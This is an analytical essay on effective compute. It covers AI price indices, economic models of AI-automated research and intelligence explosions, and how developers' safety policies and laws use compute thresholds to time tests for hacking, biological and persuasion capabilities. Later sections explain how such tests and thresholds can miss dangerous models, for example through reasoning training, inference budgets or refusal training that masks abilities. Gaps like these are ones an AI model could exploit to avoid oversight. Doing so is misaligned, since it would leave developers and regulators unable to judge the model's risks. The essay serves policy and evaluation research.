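The table shows the overall gain of a method that is worth 10x on every existing skill and also adds one skill that the baseline could never reach:

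| Elasticity of substitution | New skill takes 10% of compute | New skill takes 50% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.3x | 11.9x |
| 2 | 11.1x | 20x |
| 1.5 | 12.3x | 40x |
| 1.1 | 29x | 10,240x |
| 1 or less | unbounded | unbounded |

Ignoring a new skill barely changes the measured gain if the skill is easy to replace and not widely used. If users can't do without it, the correct measure of the gain is infinite. For example, no amount of extra translation will satisfy someone who needs a proof that no earlier model could write.

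### Missing prices, limited compute and different users

The biggest practical obstacle is that skills have no spending shares. AI companies sell subscriptions and tokens, and they generally charge as much per token for a translation as for a proof. Records of what customers use models for could provide rough shares. Estimating $\sigma$ would be harder, because it requires data on how customers respond when one skill becomes cheaper relative to another. Training compute is also difficult to divide between skills, because the same training run improves both mathematics and recall, whereas money a household spends on bread can't also buy milk.

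The analogy also assumes that a user can make up for a missing skill by getting more of the others. In the example with equal shares and $\sigma = 2$, a user without mathematics would need four times as much recall to be equally well off. If recall means the number of questions answered, the user can get four times as many answers. But if it means accuracy, and the model is already right 95% of the time, no amount of compute can quadruple it. The overall gain could then be infinite even though $\sigma$ is above 1. The analogy therefore works better for inference compute, which lets a model do more work, than for training compute, which makes the model better. Even where more training would help, there may be too little text for a much larger run.

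The gain from a new ability also differs between users. If existing skills stay the same and $\sigma = 1.5$, a new mathematical ability that takes half of a researcher's compute gives an overall gain of 4x, while a translator who never uses it has a gain of 1x, or no improvement. A consumer price index usually weights people by how much they spend, so the largest customers count most. That is reasonable for measuring a market, but it doesn't give a gain that applies to every user.

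### Price indices for AI

AI models have prices, unlike separate skills. Most studies of these prices choose a level of benchmark performance and track the cheapest model that reaches it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Such a series can begin only when a model first reaches the chosen level. If no earlier model could do a task, the series omits the gain from the task becoming possible and records only the price falls that follow.

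Zhu built a broader index from 21,024 posted prices, most of them from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores. He compared two methods for January 2025 to July 2026. The first, a matched-model index, tracks each model's price from month to month and fell by about 7% a year. A new model enters only in its second month, so this method misses any gain from a much better model that launches at the price of an older one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar method to price software in the consumer price index.

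The second method is a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality:

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

Here $\theta$ is a single capability score that Zhu fitted to the benchmarks, and $\delta_t$ tracks the price of a given capability from month to month. This index fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. Half of the decline occurred in two months, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February 2025 and the two smallest versions of GPT-5 that September.

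The hedonic index gives even unprecedented abilities a finite earlier price by extending the line relating price to capability beyond the best model then on sale. In Zhu's simplest fit, which treats the capability scores as exact, $\beta$ is typically 1.00, so the implied earlier price of a model one standard deviation more capable than the previous best would be 2.7 times as high. This estimates what sellers would have charged, not the price at which nobody would have bought, so Zhu says that the index describes posted prices and does not measure how much buyers gained.

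Zhu also replaced every benchmark score of zero with 0.1% before fitting the capability scores, which gave complete failures a finite value. Halving that value barely changed the result, but the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models showed possible signs of contamination. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but in the simplest fit it reduced the yearly fall from 59% to 32%. It also lowered $\beta$ to 0.48, which reduced the implied price of the more capable model from 2.7 to 1.6 times that of the previous best.

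Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell, and he withdrew the result he had reported in an earlier version. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

None of Zhu's main indices uses spending shares, so they can't include Feenstra's correction. With those shares, one could apply it to models instead of skills. Suppose models released during a year take 60% of spending by its end, while models withdrawn during the year had 20% at its start. The ratio $\lambda_t/\lambda_{t-1}$ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The correction would lower the price index by a further 16% if $\sigma = 5$ and by 50% if $\sigma = 2$. Zhu found usage data for 56 models in 2025, but they cover only one marketplace. Even complete data would only measure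 customers' gains in money, not how much more training compute an older method would have needed to match the new models.

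## Models of AI research that separate efficiency from capability

Forecasters use effective compute to estimate what would happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Better systems would do more research and so produce better systems, but each further improvement would be harder to find. If the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The conditions for this self-sustaining acceleration depend on whether a forecast describes AI with one number or two.

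### Forecasts built on one number

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the usual approach with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in six weeks, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The general version has one parameter, $r$, the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.

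The toy example cannot represent a system that can do something new. In the general version, Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much "cognitive output" as doubling efficiency would.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the assumption behind most such forecasts. Capability $C$ depends on algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$ only through their product:

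$$C = C(A \times T)$$

Researchers can measure how capability rises with compute and apply the same slope to algorithmic improvements. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the slope is about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues use this slope to calculate how much AI must help research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. On that assumption, a one-point rise in the ECI must increase research effort by at least 15%.

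The observed return is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold benefit, which is equivalent to a 9% return compounded over those 16 points. A 15% return would have compounded to about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineers also raise total research effort by less than their own speedup, because research needs compute as well.

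I put little weight on the gap between 9% and 15%, because it depends on the assumed growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, a guess from Epoch AI's newsletter, and research effort still triples, the required return falls to about 7%, and the observed 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the required return. The return per point is probably rising too.

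The product $A \times T$ also works only if algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale, and the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests that they don't. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles $C$ from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until training compute increases. In this model, automated research on a fixed stock of chips would stall. In practice it might not, because researchers who couldn't get more compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that improvements in training data may depend less on scale, though its author still thinks the compute bottleneck makes a runaway acceleration less likely.

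### Many weak researchers and one strong one

If a single quantity measures research effort, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. More students can run more experiments, but adding students doesn't help if none of them can work out which experiments are worth running.

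There is a little evidence that AI agents have this limitation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. In a single run, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost about \$2,500 for each 1% speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

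Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency. Capability, $\alpha$, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the available compute gives $X$, the supply of AI labour measured in human researchers. He calls $X$ "effective compute", but it is based on the inference compute that runs the automated researchers, whereas the usual definition is based on training compute.

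With $L$ human researchers, and enough AI labour that people do only the tasks AI can't, research output is

$$R = \left(\frac{\alpha^{1/\sigma}}{X^{\rho}} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}}{L^{\rho}}\right)^{-1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 because research needs all of them to some extent. As $X$ grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output approaches a ceiling:

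$$R_{\max} = L(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Tadepalli sets $\sigma$ at 0.61. The formulas then give these multiples of what the human researchers would produce alone:

| AI labour per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3x | 11x |
| 100 | 5.5x | 68x |
| 1,000 | 5.8x | 207x |
| Unlimited | 5.9x | 370x |

Adding 1,000 AI researchers per human would multiply output by 1,001 if AI could replace people on every task, but by less than six if it could do only half the tasks.

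The ceiling at 50% is above 2x because people can concentrate on the other half of the tasks, and abundant work on the automated half partly makes up for the work that is still scarce. The size of this second effect depends on $\sigma$. The ceiling rises from 2x to 59x as $\sigma$ goes from 0 to 0.83, the range Tadepalli uses. He took his value of 0.61 for $\sigma$ from an economic model by Epoch AI, and nobody has estimated the value for AI research.

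### Two conditions for acceleration

In Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology, $A$, determines both quantities. A 1% rise in $A$ raises efficiency by $\eta$% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by $\mu$%. Research raises $A$ in turn, with diminishing returns:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$\dot{A}$ is the rate at which technology improves, and $\delta$ is a constant. A higher $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find faster, and $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. With fixed chips and human researchers, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both

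$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The left-hand sides are the efficiency returns and the capability returns. If only the capability returns exceed 1, AI can do more and more tasks, but a nearly fixed supply of AI labour must cover them all. If only the efficiency returns exceed 1, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that still require humans hold research back.

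Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed humans. He then draws random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times.

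| | Point estimate | 95% interval | Simulations that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

An acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, which used ranges chosen to span the published evidence. He warns that this share is not the probability of an acceleration. In another 37% of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

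The estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1 that whether it falls above or below depends on how the evidence is weighted. Tadepalli averages four rates, giving half the weight to the falling price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond and a sixth to each of the other three, which concern training. One of the training rates, 9% a year, counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Weighting all four rates equally would lower the estimate to 0.92, while dropping the 9% rate would raise it to about 1.26.

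The capability estimate relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. It also assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. That puts all research tasks on a single scale of difficulty, so the estimate can't represent uneven skills, such as being good at long coding jobs and bad at quick judgements about what to try next.

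### Research skills that pull ahead of other skills

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic output. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so progress in them could accelerate while progress in the broad ones does not.

Suppose that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements arrive 1.2% faster. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.2 is more than 1. If the same 1% rise also weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is less than 1, the growth of broad capabilities slows down while AI research speeds up.

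This could happen if automated research had plenty of data and easy checks for its own tasks, such as making code run faster, but lacked data on most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would also reach mathematics and much of programming, so it would still affect the economy, though very unevenly. It might also spread to fields with little data if, for example, automated researchers discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

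An acceleration can also be brief if AI improves only some parts of training. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt.

Narrow capabilities also complicate the 15% threshold, because the ECI combines research skills with other skills. If research skills start to rise faster than the index, the next one-point gain on the ECI could add much more research effort than the last one did.

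### The case for keeping one number

A forecast can allow for partial automation without adding a second variable to effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies a more elaborate forecasting model and defends the result as "more understandable and robust". In the simpler model, effective compute determines the share of research that is automated. One parameter sets the level of effective compute at which AI can automate half of research, and another, $v$, sets how quickly the share rises from there. Software has to improve by a factor of $e^{1/v}$ for the share to go from 50% to 73%. The median forecast is more than 99% automation in late 2032. METR (2026) describes the assumptions behind the parameter values as "basically educated guesses", but there are few enough of them that a reader can change each one and see how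 the forecast responds.

More detailed models need more guesses of this kind. Tadepalli has to assume a value for $\sigma$, which nobody has measured, and a distribution of task lengths, which he can observe only in part. But learning either one exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an acceleration occurs. Learning the rate of efficiency progress, which a one-number model also needs, would remove 45%.

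If skills keep rising together, as benchmark scores mostly have, a given amount of effective compute will keep corresponding to roughly the same share of research being automated, and one number will be enough. But skills might stop rising together if automated researchers concentrate on whatever is easiest to check.

### Where the forecasts differ

The two kinds of model give similar odds that AI progress accelerates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which uses one number, has a median $r$ of 1.2 and puts the chance at about 60%. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates in 49% of simulations. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The 60% also applies only once AI can do all AI research, whereas in Tadepalli's model some tasks always remain for humans, and AI that chose research directions better than any person would count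 only as more efficient.

Models with a single effective-compute number and models that separate efficiency from capability differ on how much cheaper AI labour would speed up research. In a single-number model, running ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips counts as nearly a tenfold increase in research effort. In Tadepalli's model, going from 100 to 1,000 AI researchers per human adds only 6% to output if AI can do half the tasks, but triples it if AI can do 90%. Falling inference costs would therefore be a poor guide to the pace of research without some measure of the share of tasks AI still can't do.

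In a model with one effective-compute number, regulators can reduce the chance of an acceleration by slowing any kind of software progress. Tadepalli, who models efficiency and capability separately, recommends that they slow efficiency first, because slower capability growth would not affect the long-run acceleration until capability returns fell below efficiency returns. At his central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. At the top of his interval, it would take a 60% reduction.

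## Whether dangerous capabilities follow aggregate effective compute

Regulators and AI companies worry most about a few specific abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Early safety policies used effective compute to decide when to test for these abilities. A developer can estimate a planned model's effective compute in advance, but can't test the model until some version exists. Timing the tests this way is safe only if dangerous abilities don't grow much faster than aggregate effective compute.

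### Testing at each multiple of effective compute

Anthropic (2023) said in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, that it would test for dangerous abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including during training. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Testing continuously was impractical because serious tests take a long time.

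A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern. A model that barely passed one round would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which is within the sixfold buffer.

That calculation assumes that the dangerous ability grows at the same rate as the aggregate. Suppose a model's effective compute for hacking rises 8x while its overall effective compute rises 4x. The model could then pass the danger level before the next test. The buffer is large enough only if, on a logarithmic scale, effective compute for hacking grows less than about 1.3 times as fast as the aggregate (ln 6 divided by ln 4).

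Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through a model's loss on a test text, which could also hide dangerous improvements. A technique that leaves this loss unchanged, as chain of thought does, could greatly improve a model's hacking ability without triggering the 4x rule, and only the tests run every three months would detect the improvement.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's compute threshold, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

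### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic relaxed its rule in October 2024. It would now check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than 4x since the last full assessment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the company promised to make this check only "routinely", which sets no deadline.

Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had left out basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company considered the risk low. A member of its stress-testing team said in the LessWrong discussion that the tests had significantly underestimated the models' capabilities, but that this did not matter because the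 models were far enough from the thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, bases the timing of risk analyses on the calendar and on the company's judgement of capability and risk instead of on a multiple of compute. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

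The other two companies made similar changes. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with agents and updates that bring a large jump in capability. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promises to regularly test its most powerful models and any model that seems exceptionally more capable than earlier ones.

### Hacking

The best evidence on how fast a dangerous ability is growing concerns cyber attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later every 4.7 months. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's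 index of general capability, the ECI, has meanwhile risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Hours and index points are different units, so these figures don't show that hacking ability has grown faster than overall capability. METR's time horizon, which mostly covers software tasks, doubles with roughly every 5 ECI points, so a gain of 14 points a year would double it about every 4.3 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would be growing slightly more slowly than the horizon for software tasks in general.

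The change in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is more suggestive. If the index rose by 14 points a year throughout, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete first doubled with every 9.3 points and later with every 5.5. Hacking ability would then have begun to improve faster relative to general capability. But a change in the tasks could have had the same effect, and so could a change in the number of tokens allowed, since models do much better at cyber attacks when they can use more inference compute.

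A better comparison would use the same models for both measures. Researchers could plot the logarithm of cyber task length against the ECI for models released before 2026, fit a line, and check whether later models lie above it by more than the usual scatter. All the models would need the same token budget. Two models with equal ECI scores but different release dates would be especially informative. If the newer one could complete much longer attacks, hacking ability would have improved faster than aggregate capability.

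One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning suits hacking better than laboratory biology. A program can easily check whether an attack has gained access to a computer, but laboratory work provides no such quick, cheap signal.

### Biology and persuasion

The only randomised trial of novices doing relevant laboratory work used models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) assigned 153 people to work either with language models or with only the internet. The main measure was whether they completed a set of tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

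The trial had too few successes to give a precise estimate of any effect. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of the models, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate or made success much less likely. The result also can't show whether models' biological ability has kept pace with the index since then, because no comparable trial has used newer models.

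Companies have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for such evidence. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company later said that the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. This precaution is compatible with the trial's result, but it isn't evidence that the ability has grown.

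"Biological capability" also covers more than one skill. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training obtain and use known kinds of weapon. A second concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. A trial with novices is relevant only to the first threshold. The first depends more on factual knowledge and practical instructions and the second more on research ability, so these skills could improve at different rates.

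Research on persuasion has produced a striking result but no trend to compare with the index. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. To learn whether persuasion follows the aggregate, researchers would have to repeat such experiments with older and newer models, using the same topics and kinds of audience. A weak relationship would be unsurprising if persuasion depended more on training for conversation than on skill at mathematics and code.

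### A threshold for the speed of AI research

Anthropic's policy also counts the ability to automate AI research as dangerous, since it could quickly bring about the other dangers. One way to cross the threshold for this ability is for overall capability to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate reached without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speedup.

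A footnote in the policy expresses the doubled rate of progress in terms of effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9x. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or 81x. Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to run tests, and now uses it to illustrate how fast progress would have to be to count as doubled.

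METR spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of progress inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. If the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, then in the footnote's example 1.9 times the old rate means that effective compute grows about 65x a year (interval 27x to 470x). The index alone therefore can't show whether the rate has doubled.

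In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the data from released models could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks that adding newer internal models, which the public cannot use, rules out the single jump. Adding them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9.

METR's own caveats are more important. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

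In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because a rate of progress describes a series of models rather than any single model.

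The danger from automated AI research is defined partly in terms of aggregate effective compute. If the aggregate began growing twice as fast, other dangerous abilities would not necessarily do the same. If it mostly reflects tasks that are easy to check, hacking ability is likely to speed up with it, but practical biology skills may not.

### Hazardous abilities and safety properties

*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that some dangerous abilities follow the aggregate. Ren and colleagues collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks. They used the first principal component of these scores, which explained about three-quarters of the variation, as a measure of general capability. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on that measure matched their ranking on various benchmarks that researchers present as safety tests.

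"Safetywashing" compared models' general capability with their scores on safety benchmarks. One of these was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. More capable models knew more of the answers, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. Correlations were also high, at about 0.8, for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

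Scores on other safety tests did not rise with general capability in the same way, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and avoidance of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The scoring method could also change the correlation. Results on the Brier score, which rewards both correct answers and well-judged confidence, correlated almost perfectly with general capability, while results on a score that measures only how well confidence matches accuracy hardly correlated with it.

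The WMDP result is good evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with general capability across a wide range of models, but weaker evidence about how two leading models compare. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about one pair of models in seven would rank in opposite orders on the two measures, and that share would be higher among models of similar capability. Answering WMDP's multiple-choice questions is also much easier than carrying out an attack. The models in the analysis came out before reasoning training became common, and that training has improved performance on difficult science questions far more than factual recall.

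Hazardous abilities are things a model can do, while honesty and robustness describe how it behaves when it has a choice or when someone tries to manipulate it. Developers can train for honesty and robustness separately, so these properties don't necessarily rise with aggregate effective compute. For example, GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor far more in avoiding made-up answers than in factual accuracy. High effective compute is a good reason to test a model for hazardous abilities, but it is no evidence that the model is honest or hard to manipulate.

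Safety training can make a dangerous ability harder to detect. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test it is able to pass. If someone stole the model and removed the refusals with further training, the ability would remain. The company therefore planned to test for autonomous abilities using models trained to be as helpful as possible.

### What training-compute thresholds miss

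Laws usually set thresholds in raw training compute, without adjusting for better methods. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI explains that this was reasonable when lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model.

Reasoning training weakened the relationship between effective compute and capability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the score.

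Suppose a law sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer uses $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training and another 5% for reasoning training, which keeps the total below the threshold. If reasoning training improves performance on science and mathematics as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the model will perform on those subjects like an ordinary model trained with about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. On tasks where reasoning training doesn't help, it will perform like an ordinary model just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover this model, but it would also cover ordinary models with a tenth of its effective compute on science.

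Regulators' compute counts leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. When a developer distills one model into another, regulators usually don't count the teacher model's compute. Synthetic data also takes compute to generate, about a quarter as much as pre-training for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU AI Act counts this compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Neither counts the compute for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

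Inference budgets are harder to deal with because users choose them after training. A model that fails at a cyber attack with 10,000 tokens might succeed with a million, and better tools can also help without adding to its training compute. In a note for SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Eli and Joel argue that risk assessors should include such later improvements when judging models that are openly released or might be stolen. They also recommend measuring these improvements directly on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities instead of using a compute-equivalent gain averaged over ordinary tasks.

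Replacing raw compute with effective compute would solve only part of the problem. A regulator can learn the planned number of operations before training starts, but a method's gain is uncertain until someone measures it. If the gain differs between skills, the regulator must also choose which skill to base the adjustment on. An adjustment based on text prediction would miss most of the benefit of reasoning training, while one based on mathematics could greatly exaggerate the danger in biology.

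Errors of this kind are especially serious if training above the threshold is banned. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a certain size. It cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model now takes 100 times the permitted compute, it would fit under the limit after about four years at the slower rate and less than 14 months at the faster one. If methods for the dangerous skill improve faster than average, the limit would fail even sooner.

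Barnett's proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. He suggests governments may have to monitor inference if longer reasoning makes permitted models dangerous. However, if dangerous uses need a lot of inference compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments already monitor.

### Compute as a first filter

A crude threshold can still be useful if it only selects which models to test, and direct tests then determine what those models can do. Epoch AI points out that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it is comparable between companies. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in models that are among those using the most compute.

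The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with testing a safe one. Suppose that 20 new models appear in a year and two of them are dangerous. A low threshold selects twelve models for testing, including both dangerous ones and ten safe ones. A high threshold selects four, including one dangerous model and three safe ones. The low threshold is better if missing a dangerous model is worse than testing seven more safe ones, which is very likely if the dangerous model could help cause a catastrophe.

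False alarms do more harm when the consequences go beyond testing. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a failed test could pause training while the company worked out whether the test had been too cautious. A ban would prevent developers from training the model at all, so no test could later show that it would have been harmless.

If the first filter misses a dangerous model, direct tests will not catch it, because nobody runs them on a model the filter does not flag. Developers can reduce this risk with extra triggers for testing, such as a fixed time limit, a large jump on a cyber benchmark, or the use of a stronger model as a teacher. Each covers a case in which a dangerous ability might improve without much increase in training compute.

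The tests can also give the wrong answer. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. A test can also miss a capability because its budget is too small. In the company's 2023 tests of autonomous abilities, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, each limited to about \$1,000. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail such a task about nine times out of ten, but an attacker who could afford 1,000 tries with it, for up to a million dollars, would almost certainly succeed at least once.
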